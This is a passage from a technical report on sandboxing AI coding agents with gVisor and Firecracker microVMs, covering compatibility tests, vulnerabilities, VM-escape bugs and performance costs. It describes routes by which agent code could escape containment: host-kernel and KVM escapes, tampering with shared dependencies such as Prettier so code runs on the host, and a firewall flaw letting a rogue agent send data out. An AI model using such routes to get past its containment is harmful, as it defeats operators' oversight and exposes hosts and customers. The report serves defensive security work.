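| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten datasets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

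About 13% of the tasks failed even under runc, often because of unreliable tests or missing dependencies. The rates for Multi-SWE-RL are low mainly because Tencent's test system was not yet fully adapted to that dataset. Without the runc column, a reader could have blamed gVisor for all of these failures.

The fixes gained about 1,290 tasks, roughly 90% of them in SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-RL. The failures were concentrated in a few software projects, so one fix sometimes repaired hundreds of tasks.

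gVisor's final lead of 0.13 percentage points doesn't mean that it runs software better than Linux. The totals offset tasks that failed only in gVisor against tasks that happened to fail only under runc. Two of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks still failed, and Multi-SWE-RL remained almost a point below runc. But the remaining differences are small, and an operator who moves similar work to gVisor can expect to lose few correct results.

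### Which differences appeared

Some failures were plain bugs in the Sentry. Tencent's engineers noticed that tmux, which their agents use to keep terminal sessions open, was using 96.6% of a processor core while idle. tmux calls `poll` to wait for activity on a list of files and connections. Linux writes the result into a separate field of that list, but the Sentry was also changing the field that held tmux's request. As a result, tmux could not remove closed connections from the list and kept checking them constantly. After the engineers corrected `poll`, the load fell to zero.

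Other failures came from features that gVisor lacked. Tests for the file-synchronization program syncthing failed because the Sentry did not implement `copy_file_range`, which copies data between files, and did not notify programs when another program emptied a file while opening it. Some programs looked for system files that didn't exist in the sandbox, such as `/proc/sys/fs/pipe-max-size`. Terminals also behaved differently than on Linux. For example, closing one did not send its programs a hang-up signal. Tencent's engineers fixed these problems, and gVisor has accepted more than ten of their changes.

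gVisor did not cause the remaining failures, although some occurred more often in it. An Android project used the build tool Gradle to run its clean-up and tests in parallel, so one task was deleting a directory while another was still writing to it. The command often failed in gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs under runc. System calls take longer in gVisor, which gave the tasks more time to interfere with each other. Running the clean-up first, as a separate command, solved the problem. A test for the website generator Jekyll failed about a third of the time with or without gVisor, depending on the order in which the tests ran.

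This evidence is limited because Tencent's engineers compared test results and did not try to break out of the sandbox. They covered work on ordinary processors, mostly software test suites, so the results are weaker evidence about databases or unusual network tools. Keeping gVisor compatible also takes continuing work, because Linux keeps adding features and developers have to reimplement each useful one.

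Users have found other problems. Perot and Chen had to give the containers of one service fixed network addresses, because the tool docker-compose sets up container names in a way that does not work with gVisor's separate network code. In *runsc sandbox boot hangs (busy-spin) when many sandboxes start concurrently*, Nadkarni (2026) reports that some sandboxes never finished starting when many started at once on one machine. This is one user's report, and Tencent's volume suggests that the problem isn't general, but it would matter to an operator who starts many agents together.

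### GPU access

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, are the main exception to gVisor's rule against passing requests through to the host. The GPU driver is a large piece of code in the host kernel, and the Sentry does not replace it. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, gVisor relays driver operations to the host's driver with little loss of speed. A sandboxed program with GPU access can therefore reach some of the driver's code, and a bug there could let it into the host kernel even if the Sentry has no flaw. Perot also lists GPU access among the features that require a looser host filter.

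The developers respond that GPU access is optional. Most coding agents don't need it in their sandbox, because the model usually runs elsewhere. Perot and Chen ran three agents, each in its own gVisor sandbox, and gave the GPUs only to a fourth sandbox that ran the models. The agents sent their requests to it over the network. An agent that trains models or runs GPU code itself can't avoid the exposure this way.

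### gVisor's own vulnerabilities

There appears to be no published case of a program escaping from a gVisor sandbox to its host. That is encouraging, but it is unclear how hard skilled attackers have tried. Researchers have found several flaws in gVisor.

The flaw that came closest to an escape was an early mistake in the second barrier. Vulners' *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability* explains that the Sentry's seccomp filter allowed `renameat`, which renames files, before the Sentry was confined to its own directory tree. An attacker who had already taken over the Sentry could have renamed files on the host. The Sentry now has an empty directory tree, which prevents this.

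CVE-2025-2713 was a local privilege escalation in `runsc`, the program that sets up the sandbox. According to Mondoo's *CVE 2025 2713*, unprivileged users could read restricted files because the process ran with root-like permissions until it created its first child. The vulnerability's severity is 6.8 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard scale. The description covers users of the machine but does not mention code inside a sandbox.

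releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* also lists a bug in the Sentry's shared-memory code, with a severity of 7.5 on an older version of the scale, and a bug in its tracking of mounts, with 4.8. The mount bug let root inside a sandbox crash that sandbox. For a single agent, this is only a nuisance, since the agent loses its own environment. It is more serious if an operator puts several agents or customers in the same sandbox, which gVisor's developers advise against in any case.

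## MicroVMs: a separate kernel behind hardware virtualization

gVisor's developers have to write their own version of every Linux feature that programs need. A virtual machine avoids this work by giving the agent an ordinary Linux kernel of its own, and the processor keeps that guest kernel apart from the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few devices. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs microVMs, and several cloud platforms use it to contain agents' code.

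### How a guest kernel runs

Modern processors have a separate mode for virtual machines. In this mode, the guest kernel handles its programs' system calls and manages its own memory without help from the host. When the guest needs something from outside, such as a device, the processor leaves this mode and returns control to the host kernel. This switch is called an exit.

The processor also translates memory addresses twice. The guest kernel's tables map a program's addresses to the guest's physical addresses, and tables that the host kernel controls map those to the machine's physical addresses. The guest can't read the host's memory, or another guest's, because the host's tables don't map any of its addresses to that memory.

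KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is the part of the Linux kernel that controls this mode and lets programs use it through the device file `/dev/kvm`. A program that runs a virtual machine this way is called a monitor. Firecracker is a monitor that uses a separate process for each microVM. The process sets aside some of its memory for the guest, loads the guest kernel there and uses KVM to run it.

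Suppose an agent runs `grep -r timeout src` inside a microVM:

1. `grep` calls `openat`, and the guest kernel handles the call. Firecracker and the host's file code play no part unless the guest needs something from its disk.
2. `grep` calls `read`. If the data is already in the guest's page cache, the guest kernel returns it at once.
3. If not, the guest kernel writes a request for certain disk blocks into a queue in memory and notifies the virtual disk. The queue follows virtio, a standard for virtual devices for which Linux already has drivers.
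4. The notification causes an exit, and KVM passes it on to Firecracker.
5. Firecracker reads the blocks from a file on the host that serves as the guest's disk. It copies them into the guest's memory and signals that they have arrived.

The request in step 3 contains block numbers, not file names, so the guest can't use a symbolic link or a `..` in a path to reach the host's files. gVisor's Sentry has to guard against such paths.

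### What the guest can reach

The table compares the host code behind an agent's actions in an ordinary container and in a Firecracker microVM.

| What the agent does | Host code in a container | Host code in a microVM |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a file | The host kernel's filesystem code | Firecracker's disk device, and a plain read of the disk file |
| Starts a process | The host kernel's process code | None beyond KVM's memory handling |
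| Runs a debugger | The host kernel's ptrace code | The same |
| Requests an io_uring ring or AF_ALG socket | The host kernel's code, unless a filter refuses | The same |
| Sends a network packet | The host kernel's network code | Firecracker's network device, then part of the host kernel's network code |

Docker's default filter lets a container make several hundred of the host's system calls, while a guest can't make any of them directly. In Kurmus and colleagues' terms, the entry functions for a guest are the KVM code that handles exits and any host code that Firecracker calls with data from the guest. The last row of the table matters most because a guest's packets still reach the host kernel.

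Firecracker offers a network card, a disk, a channel for exchanging data with the host, a serial console and few other devices. General-purpose monitors such as QEMU can also emulate many older devices, each with code that a guest could attack. Firecracker's smaller set of devices can still contain bugs, and NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one in its code for presenting virtio devices. Root in the guest could use it to crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host, though running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The bug affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.7 out of 10 on the newest scale (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026).

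Because the guest kernel serves only the agent, the operator can let the agent run as root inside the microVM with every capability, install packages, attach a debugger to any process and create user namespaces. Compatibility is also less of a problem than with gVisor, since the guest runs a real Linux kernel.

A bug in the guest kernel then harms mainly the agent's own environment. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, says Copy Fail did not affect its service because every sandbox has its own kernel and therefore its own page cache. E2B was promoting its product, but the explanation agrees with Red Hat's test of the exploit.

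### The jailer

An attacker who takes over Firecracker controls a process on the host. Firecracker therefore comes with a program called the jailer, which starts it under many of the restrictions that container sandboxes apply to the agent.

The jailer starts as root. It closes any files it inherited and clears its environment variables, since either could expose the host's secrets to a compromised monitor. It then creates a mount namespace and changes the process's root directory to one prepared for this microVM alone. The directory holds a copy of Firecracker, the guest's kernel and disk, and the device files for KVM and virtual network connections. The operator can also request a cgroup and separate network and PID namespaces. Finally, the jailer switches to an unprivileged account, which removes root's capabilities, and starts Firecracker.

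Before the guest runs, Firecracker installs seccomp filters on its own threads. Each kind of thread has its own allowlist, so a thread that runs a virtual processor can make different system calls from one that handles devices. The filters have to allow `ioctl` because Firecracker uses it to control KVM. Unlike a container's profile, they also check the `ioctl` command number, which seccomp can read because it is a plain value in a register, and accept only the commands Firecracker needs.

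Firecracker's filters can be this narrow because its developers know every system call it makes, which nobody can know in advance for an agent. Moving the agent into a virtual machine therefore replaces an unpredictable program on the host with a predictable one, which seccomp and namespaces suit much better.

According to iTnews, the jailer limits what an attacker can do after compromising the Firecracker process. An attacker who managed to run code through a bug like CVE-2026-5747 would have an unprivileged account, a nearly empty file tree and a short list of permitted system calls. But the host kernel enforces these limits, so the jailer offers much less protection if the guest can corrupt that kernel.

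### Platforms that run agents in virtual machines

Vercel (2026), a cloud company, runs each sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM, on physical servers rented from AWS. Inside the microVM, a Linux container runs the customer's code. Vercel treats the container as a convenience for developers and the microVM as the security boundary. It assumes that the code is hostile, has root in the container and controls the guest kernel, so it doesn't count an escape from the container into the guest as a security failure.

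A firewall on the host, outside the agent's reach, checks each outgoing connection against the domains and addresses the customer has allowed. It can also add passwords or API keys to requests as they leave, so the credentials never enter the microVM.

According to Prasakis, AWS uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, which run customers' code without requiring them to manage servers. Of the 22 agent sandboxes he lists, 12 run the agent on a separate kernel by default, including Docker Sandboxes and his own SideKernel, which run on a developer's Mac. He was looking for products similar to his, so the proportion doesn't measure how common virtual machines are among agent users.

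Codex instead restricts commands where they already run, on the developer's machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that many developers have customized their laptops in ways that are laborious to reproduce elsewhere, and that some work depends on tools installed on the host. A virtual machine also takes time to boot and needs memory for its own kernel, and this overhead matters more on a laptop than on a server.

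### PwnEscape

In August 2026, Vercel invited researchers to break out of its sandbox, offering up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the bug that earned the maximum reward, CVE-2026-99999, or PwnEscape. It is the best test so far of how well microVMs contain agent code.

His team began by asking how far a guest could affect the host kernel without attacking KVM, according to CNews' *Где остановится атака* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while people directed the search and tested the results on their own machines. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the search took three days and cost less than $700 in model use.

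The bug was in the host kernel's code for IPv4 packets, although Vercel's chief executive first announced it as a flaw in KVM (Cybernews, *Massive zero-day*, 2026). Packets carry a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can send a packet without a finished checksum, along with instructions for how to calculate it and where to write it. The host kernel did not check these instructions thoroughly, so a guest could make the kernel write the checksum over part of the packet's header after it had validated the header. The kernel then relied on the altered header and copied memory from beyond the end of the packet.

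According to Yibelo, the underlying fault was that one piece of kernel code kept relying on its check of a packet after another piece had changed the packet. A seccomp supervisor that lets the original system call run is open to a similar mistake.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed Yibelo's memory leak on its live service. Each packet could carry out about 32 bytes of the host's memory, for as long as the guest kept sending. Yibelo also crashed the host and ran code on it as root, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

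A guest in a microVM can still reach the host kernel, because that kernel has to process the guest's packets. Firecracker hands them over with an ordinary write, which its seccomp filter must allow, and the filter can't inspect the packet because it lies behind a pointer. This disproves the strongest form of a common argument for microVMs, Prasakis's claim that the host's kernel "is not reachable" from one, so an attacker would have to escape through the monitor. KVM also runs inside the Linux kernel with the same privileges as the network code, as CNews points out, so a fault in either can give an attacker control of the whole host.

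An operator can avoid this path by starting the microVM without a network card if the agent doesn't need network access. A search through local files would run normally, but most coding agents need to download packages.

### Running without the jailer

For the code-execution demonstration, Yibelo started Firecracker 1.16.1 directly as root, without the jailer. The attack made the Firecracker process run a function of his choice, which therefore ran as root. With the jailer, the function would have run under an unprivileged account.

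The missing jailer makes the demonstration less realistic, since operators of production systems should use it. But the jailer might not have stopped a determined attacker. Yibelo reached the Firecracker process by altering host kernel memory, and someone with that ability could try to attack the kernel's own records of privileges instead, though it is unproven that this would work against a jailed Firecracker. The jailer also wouldn't prevent the memory leak, which needs only outgoing packets. pwn.ai said that it found no misconfiguration and that Vercel had hardened its sandbox beyond normal industry standards.

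### Severity and the fix

The Linux kernel's CVE team rated PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assumed that the attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. The difference matters little to an operator whose agent is already root there.

AWS said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected and that customers didn't need to act. Vercel's servers were also EC2 machines, but they were rented physical servers, on which the customer usually runs the host kernel. Companies that run their own KVM hosts had to install a fixed kernel and reboot, because changes inside a guest can't repair the host.

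According to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, the flaw dates back to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which adds a check in five places to stop a checksum from overwriting the IPv4 header. He described it as a defence-in-depth measure, and developers still plan a fuller check on packets as they enter the kernel. Until that exists, similar mistakes may remain in code that uses the same guest-supplied instructions. Yibelo expects researchers to find more.

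The network developers accepted the fix on 8 October, and it reached the main Linux kernel on 14 October, the day before the CVE became public. The details were hard to keep secret in the meantime. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reported that Adel Ka, a security engineer at Perplexity AI, said he rediscovered the bug in under two hours using an AI assistant and a one-word hint, "VirtIO".

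By the end of October, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels, but SUSE and Ubuntu had not finished theirs. Among hosting companies, Netcup began restarting its servers to apply the fix, while Hetzner installed a temporary eBPF filter. Nobody has confirmed an attack that used the bug.

### Escapes through KVM itself

Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, disclosed three more escapes in 2026, all in KVM. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) describes how a guest on an Arm processor can run commands on the host as root (CVE-2026-46316). The cause was a race condition in the code that emulates the hardware for delivering interrupts. Kim believes this is the first public escape exploit for KVM on Arm.

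Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a use-after-free in KVM's shadow MMU that affects Intel and AMD processors. The shadow MMU is an older method in which KVM combines the two sets of memory tables in software. According to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, most hosts let the processor do this work and so don't use the old code. Nested virtualization brings it back into use. Google paid Kim, who discovered the bug, $250,000.

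Kim's *Zapscape* reports another use-after-free in the same part of KVM (CVE-2026-64561), which threatens hosts that accept untrusted guests and offer them nested virtualization. An operator can keep an agent away from both shadow MMU bugs by leaving nested virtualization off. This is much like blocking an unneeded system call, but it rules out some tasks. An agent testing an Android app, for example, may need an emulator that runs slowly without nested virtualization.

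CNews argues that virtualization software is better judged by where a successful attack ends than by its CVE count. By that measure, a bug in Firecracker is less serious than one in KVM or the host's network code, because exploiting it leaves the attacker in a jailed process, while exploiting either of the others leads into the host kernel.

### Shared folders, devices and network access

Most ways around a microVM don't require a kernel bug at all. Operators create them when they connect the agent to things it needs.

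A shared folder is the most obvious connection between the virtual machine and the host. In Prasakis's threat model, SideKernel is meant to protect only the parts of the host's disk that the user has not mounted in the sandbox. That would have protected none of the disk in the Claude Cowork case, because the virtual machine had the Mac's whole disk mounted.

Sharing a single project is much safer, but the host may later run what the agent has written there. OpenAI gives an example for Codex that applies equally to a virtual machine with a shared project. An agent could alter the copy of the code formatter Prettier in `node_modules`, the folder where JavaScript projects keep their dependencies. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the agent's code then runs outside the sandbox. Git often ignores that folder, so the change might not appear in a review. The operator can reduce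 this risk by keeping dependencies on the guest's own disk and sharing only the source files, but build scripts and Git hooks in the project need the same care.

Access to `/dev/kvm` can also weaken the boundary. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and similar systems, any user can open this file, so Januscape could also let a local user become root, according to Kim (The Hacker News, 2026). An agent outside a virtual machine can also reach KVM's code in the host kernel if an operator passes `/dev/kvm` into its container so that it can start virtual machines. The bubblewrap option `--dev` avoids this by creating a minimal `/dev` without that file.

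Giving a guest direct control of a physical GPU has a different risk. The GPU can read and write memory without going through the processor, so the host relies on separate hardware, the IOMMU, to keep it within the guest's memory. If the host misconfigures the IOMMU, the guest could use the GPU to get around the tables that otherwise confine it.

Network access is the hardest to limit, because the agent usually needs it. When announcing its challenge, Vercel warned that agents can escape containment without crossing a virtual machine's boundary if they find one network path that the operator overlooked. In Red Hat's test, the secrets left the virtual machine through such a path.

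*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in how Vercel's firewall handled digital certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. An agent could exploit it to send data to a server the customer had not approved. AIR's method did not depend on a bug in Firecracker or the host kernel, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped it. Keeping credentials on the host, as Vercel's firewall allows, limits what an agent can steal through such a flaw, but the agent can still send out the source code it is working on.

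## What isolation costs in speed, startup and memory

A sandbox can add time to every system call a program makes. It also takes time to start, and it holds memory for as long as it exists. A simple model gives a rough figure for the added time:

```
slowdown ≈ system calls per second of work × extra time per call
```

Suppose a program makes 50,000 calls for every second it runs without the sandbox. If the sandbox adds 100 nanoseconds to each call, the program takes 5 milliseconds longer for each of those seconds, a slowdown of 0.5%. If the sandbox adds 2 microseconds, the slowdown is 10%. With the same 2-microsecond delay, a program that makes 500,000 calls a second would take twice as long.

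The slowdown therefore depends as much on the program as on the sandbox. Code that does arithmetic in memory can run for seconds with hardly any system calls, while a `grep` over thousands of small files does little except open, read and close them. The model is rough because a sandbox slows some calls more than others and may also slow memory access. The delay may not be noticeable when a program is waiting for a disk or a server.

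### Filters in the host kernel

Seccomp adds little overhead. *SFIP* (2022), a paper on a defence that checks the order of a program's system calls, reports a microbenchmark (a test that repeats one small operation many times) in which seccomp added 15.23% to the time of a system call. If an unfiltered call takes 200 nanoseconds (an illustrative figure), the filter adds about 30, and a program that makes 50,000 calls a second slows by 0.15%. Much of the delay probably arises because a process with any filter takes a longer path through the kernel's entry code.

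Caching reduces the time that long filters add to system calls. Since version 5.11, Linux has worked out in advance which call numbers a filter always allows, whatever the arguments, and recorded them in a bitmap. When a program makes one of those calls, the kernel looks up a single bit and skips the filter. A call to `read` therefore takes about as long under Docker's long allowlist as under a short one. The kernel still runs the filter for calls whose arguments matter, such as `socket` and `clone`. A research design called Draco would cache results for those calls too, by storing arguments that the filter recently allowed.

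A system call takes far longer when a supervisor handles it, because two processes have to run in turn. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) reports that `getppid`, a call that only returns a number, took 45.4 times as long with a supervisor as with an experimental in-kernel filter that applied the same logic. The supervised call took about 15,000 processor cycles, or 5 microseconds at 3 GHz. At 50,000 calls a second, the slowdown would be 25%, so a sandbox should send only infrequent calls to its supervisor.

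Wang and Zheng measured both approaches in Sandlock, on a laptop-class AMD Ryzen 5 5500U with 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Under Sandlock's static kernel rules, the database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second, against 75,500 without a sandbox, and 74,200 read requests, against 73,900. The differences are noise, as the model predicts. Each request takes at least one system call to receive it and one to answer it, or about 150,000 calls a second. An extra 30 nanoseconds per call adds less than 0.5%.

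The same Redis test in Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. Docker's virtual network is a more likely cause than its seccomp filter, since Sandlock's filter caused little slowdown. These figures come from Sandlock's developers, one of whom works for the company that publishes it.

The supervisor added clear overhead in a test of small network messages. With Sandlock on both ends, a 256-byte request and its reply, which involve at least two supervised messages, took 55 microseconds instead of 20. This delay would noticeably slow a program that exchanges thousands of small messages a second, but Wang and Zheng estimate that an agent's request to its model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds.

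Redis is an easy test for Landlock, because Landlock checks a file when a program opens it, not on each read, and Redis opens few files while it serves requests. A compiler that opens thousands of header files would show more of Landlock's overhead, but Wang and Zheng did not time any builds. Sandlock's reversible workspace is more likely than Landlock to slow a build, since by default Sandlock's supervisor intercepts every file open. If each interception added 20 microseconds, for example, a build that opens 100,000 files would take two seconds longer.

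### gVisor

gVisor intercepts every system call, so its cost depends heavily on the program. The agent's code runs directly on the processor, and a calculation that stays in memory runs at close to normal speed. A program that spends its time on small files pays at every step.

The first widely cited measurements come from *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), in which Young, Zhu and colleagues found that gVisor was 2.2 times slower than ordinary containers at simple system calls, 2.5 times slower at allocating memory and 216 times slower at opening a file. The last figure no longer describes a default gVisor installation, because directfs and systrap, which changed how gVisor handles files and system calls, became defaults in 2023. Later measurements used different tests, so they cannot show how far the figure has fallen.

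*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that run under gVisor on Kubernetes. gVisor added roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening each TCP connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. The paper calls this overhead acceptable because each model request takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds and the agents hardly wait for files. That reasoning suits an assistant that mostly calls remote services, but a coding agent does wait for files whenever it installs packages, builds a project or searches a repository.

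gVisor handles computation at good speed but is slower with memory. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) reports a test in which one program ran for 80 minutes while up to seven others put increasing load on the machine's memory. gVisor started slower than an ordinary container because it translates memory addresses twice, from the program to the Sentry and then from the Sentry to the host. As the load grew, programs running directly on the host, in ordinary containers and in gVisor all slowed down because they competed for the host kernel's memory allocator. Firecracker was unaffected because its guest gets its pages from the host around boot and manages them itself afterwards.

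Tan and colleagues write that Tencent found gVisor much cheaper than microVMs because it doesn't need physical servers. They give no prices, and the argument is weaker on clouds that offer nested virtualization. Tencent also advises users to allow more time for the first compilation of Scala projects and to run fewer CMake jobs in parallel, which suggests that gVisor's slower system calls do lengthen some builds.

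### Doing without io_uring

When an operator blocks io_uring, programs fall back on older interfaces and lose whatever speed io_uring would have added. Jasny, El-Hindi and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *High-Performance DBMSs with io_uring*, on a server with a 96-core AMD EPYC 9654P processor, eight fast solid-state drives and Linux 6.15. Their main test used a buffer manager, the part of a database that moves data between disk and memory. It ran on one core, with a workload in which about 70% of transactions needed data from disk.

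When the program issued one request at a time, it completed about 16,500 transactions a second with or without io_uring, because it spent most of its time waiting for the drives. Reading a page took 70 microseconds and writing back an old one took 12, so an average transaction waited 0.7 × 82, or about 57 microseconds. That wait alone limits the program to 17,400 transactions a second, so a faster system call makes no visible difference.

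The researchers then let the program work on up to 128 transactions at once, so it always had work to do while the drives were busy. Throughput rose to 183,000 transactions a second with io_uring and 173,000 with libaio, Linux's older interface for asynchronous disk access. Blocking io_uring therefore lowers the throughput of a program built this way by about 5%.

The gap widens when the design uses features that libaio lacks. Batching the reads raised throughput to 216,000, and registering the program's memory with the kernel in advance raised it to 238,000. Sending commands straight to the drives, polling them for results and dedicating a kernel thread to new requests raised it to 546,500. These last steps require things that a sandboxed program rarely gets, such as direct access to a drive or a spare processor core.

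Jasny and colleagues found that simply swapping in io_uring made the buffer manager 1.06 times as fast and a test that moved data between servers 1.10 times as fast. Redesigning the software around io_uring raised those figures to 2.05 and 2.31. An operator who blocks io_uring therefore loses between 5% and a little over half of these programs' speed, and the larger loss applies only to software rebuilt for io_uring.

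PostgreSQL is the program using io_uring that an agent is most likely to encounter. Version 18 can read data through io_uring, which was up to three times as fast as its old method of one blocking read after another in workloads dominated by disk access. A sandbox that denies io_uring does not force PostgreSQL 18 back to the old method, because by default it hands reads to separate worker processes. Jasny and colleagues gained another 11% to 15% by tuning the io_uring code, in scans of a 32 GB table that was not yet in memory.

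An agent that runs a project's database tests usually works with a few megabytes of data, which fit in memory. In a benchmark whose data fitted mostly in memory, io_uring's advanced features helped little, and one of them, polling the drives, slightly reduced throughput. Blocking io_uring therefore barely slows ordinary coding work. However, an agent tuning a database's disk performance would measure a slower interface than the one used in production.

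### Starting a sandbox

Wang and Zheng timed the command `/bin/echo`, which prints its arguments and exits. It took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, about 5 more than without a sandbox. Under Docker it took roughly 260 milliseconds, about 44 times as long as under Sandlock. They also list approximate startup times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but they did not test those three on their machine.

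These differences matter if the agent starts a new sandbox for each command. At 30 commands a minute, Docker's startup would take almost 8 seconds of every minute and Sandlock's less than 0.2. Most container-based agents avoid repeated startups by running all of a task's commands in one container. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that coding agents commonly get their own container for each request, while agents that answer questions or search the web can share one.

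Agache, Brooker and colleagues, who built Firecracker at AWS, reported in *Firecracker* (2020) that a microVM reached the customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, cites that work and gives a figure in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Ghosh's own system starts one microVM per agent job. Its end-to-end test takes 28.5 seconds, which includes downloading the container image and running the checks as well as booting.

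In practice, preparing files takes longer than booting a kernel. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) timed Claude Code on 144 software-repair tasks, running each in a Podman container on a 24-core Intel Core Ultra 9 285K with 128 GB of memory. The tasks took 5.8 minutes on average with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.8 minutes with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on the same machine. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of that time, not counting the image download.

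Podman isolated the containers in user namespaces and spent most of the startup time changing the ownership of each image's files to match the namespace's user IDs. The images averaged 3.5 GB and reached 17.3 GB, and nearly every task had its own, so Podman could rarely reuse the work. A developer who uses the same image every day would probably wait for this only once.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where a single training job may request 32,000 sandboxes at once. In their test, a run took 1.7 times as long when whole images were downloaded in advance as when data was loaded on demand. Loading on demand also cut disk writes by 57%. DeepSeek says that one cluster of about 160 machines starts more than 5,000 sandboxes a second at its peak, or roughly 30 per machine. DeepSeek is the only source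 for these figures, which mix containers, microVMs and other sandbox types.

### Memory per sandbox

Agache and colleagues report that the Firecracker monitor uses less than 5 MB of memory per microVM, not counting the guest kernel, the files the guest caches or the programs it runs. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Code alone used about 185 MB throughout, and the commands it ran typically raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two.

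The worst case was a task on pydicom, a medical imaging library, which used 264 MB on average and 4,060 MB at its peak. If an operator reserves 2 to 4 GB for every agent, a machine with 128 GB holds 32 to 64 agents, which use less than 36% of its processor capacity on average. Memory limits the number of agents per machine, so isolation that takes up more of it lowers that number.

When a command in a container exits, the host kernel gets its memory back at once. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel may keep the freed memory for later use, and it caches files that the host may also have cached. Huang and colleagues describe this as a main obstacle to fitting many sandboxes on a machine. DeepSeek runs up to 3,200 containers on one machine but no more than 800 microVMs, even though its software shares and reclaims memory. An average machine in its cluster has about 1.6 TB of memory, or 0.5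 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM at those limits. Both limits are DeepSeek's own figures, and the containers and microVMs may not have run the same tasks.

Memory costs money because most sandboxes are idle most of the time. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) priced agents working through Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, excluding those that need a GPU. Processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total cost with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. If a stronger sandbox needs 10% more hardware, the total bill rises by 1.6% to 7.4%. The hardware's share of the cost grows as models get cheaper, because the price of rented processors has hardly changed.

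TideSand writes the memory of idle sandboxes to disk while the model generates the next command and restores it before that command runs. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tasks as a system that reserves full resources for each agent. It runs containers, and microVMs could replace them only if they supported the same operations. A few percent of overhead from a stricter sandbox is minor compared with the gain in completed tasks.

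### How much of this an agent notices

A sandbox slows an agent down only while it is running tools. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the model took 40% to 45% of task time, tools took 13% to 24%, and startup took the rest. Without startup, the model's share rises to about 80% for Haiku and 65% for GLM. *AgentLens* (2026) also found that waiting for a remote model takes most of the time, but that tools take a substantial share, which varies widely between agent frameworks.

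A sandbox therefore lengthens a whole task by about the tools' share of the total time multiplied by their slowdown. If the sandbox makes the tools 10% slower, the task takes 1.3% to 2.4% longer. If the tools take twice as long, the task takes 13% to 24% longer. Faster models would raise these percentages, since the tools would make up more of the total time.

gVisor's overhead also depends on the kind of command. Tests took 73.3% of shell time with Haiku and 44.5% with GLM. How much gVisor slows them depends on the project, because some tests mostly compute and others start hundreds of processes. Package installation is probably among the worst cases for gVisor because it handles many small files, but it took only about 10% of shell time. Even if gVisor doubled that time, the whole task would take no more than about 2.5% longer.

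A slowdown of 2% disappears in the ordinary variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the model chose a different solution each time. A developer watching one agent would not notice the slowdown, but an operator running thousands would see it in the bill.

The exception is an agent that measures speed as part of its job. Li and colleagues tested this with AlgoTune, a set of tasks in which an agent rewrites programs to run faster. When several sandboxes competed for the same processors, programs ran more slowly and less consistently, and some agents got a different final score. TideSand avoids this by holding back the model's reply until enough processors are free. The agent only waits longer for the reply, and its timings stay accurate.

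gVisor could mislead such an agent in another way, even on an idle machine. It makes system calls expensive but leaves arithmetic alone, so the agent might work hard to remove calls that would cost almost nothing in production. For work of this kind, a microVM is a better choice if the program mostly computes. Programs that depend on disk speed are harder to place. In 2020, Agache and colleagues measured about 13,000 small disk reads a second through Firecracker on hardware capable of more than 340,000.

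### The measurements by type

The table groups the figures by what they measure, because the delay on one call, the speed of a whole program and the time to start a sandbox are not comparable. Even within a group, rows often come from different machines.

| Type | What was measured | Result | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per call | Seccomp filter | 15.23% added | Microbenchmark, 2022 | *SFIP*, research |
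| Time per call | Seccomp supervisor | 45.4 times an in-kernel filter | `getppid`, 2023 | *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, research |
| Time per call | Sandlock's supervisor, network | 35 µs added per exchange | Ryzen 5 5500U, 2026 | Wang and Zheng, maker |
| Program speed | Redis under Sandlock | Same as unconfined, within noise | Ryzen 5 5500U, 2026 | Wang and Zheng, maker |
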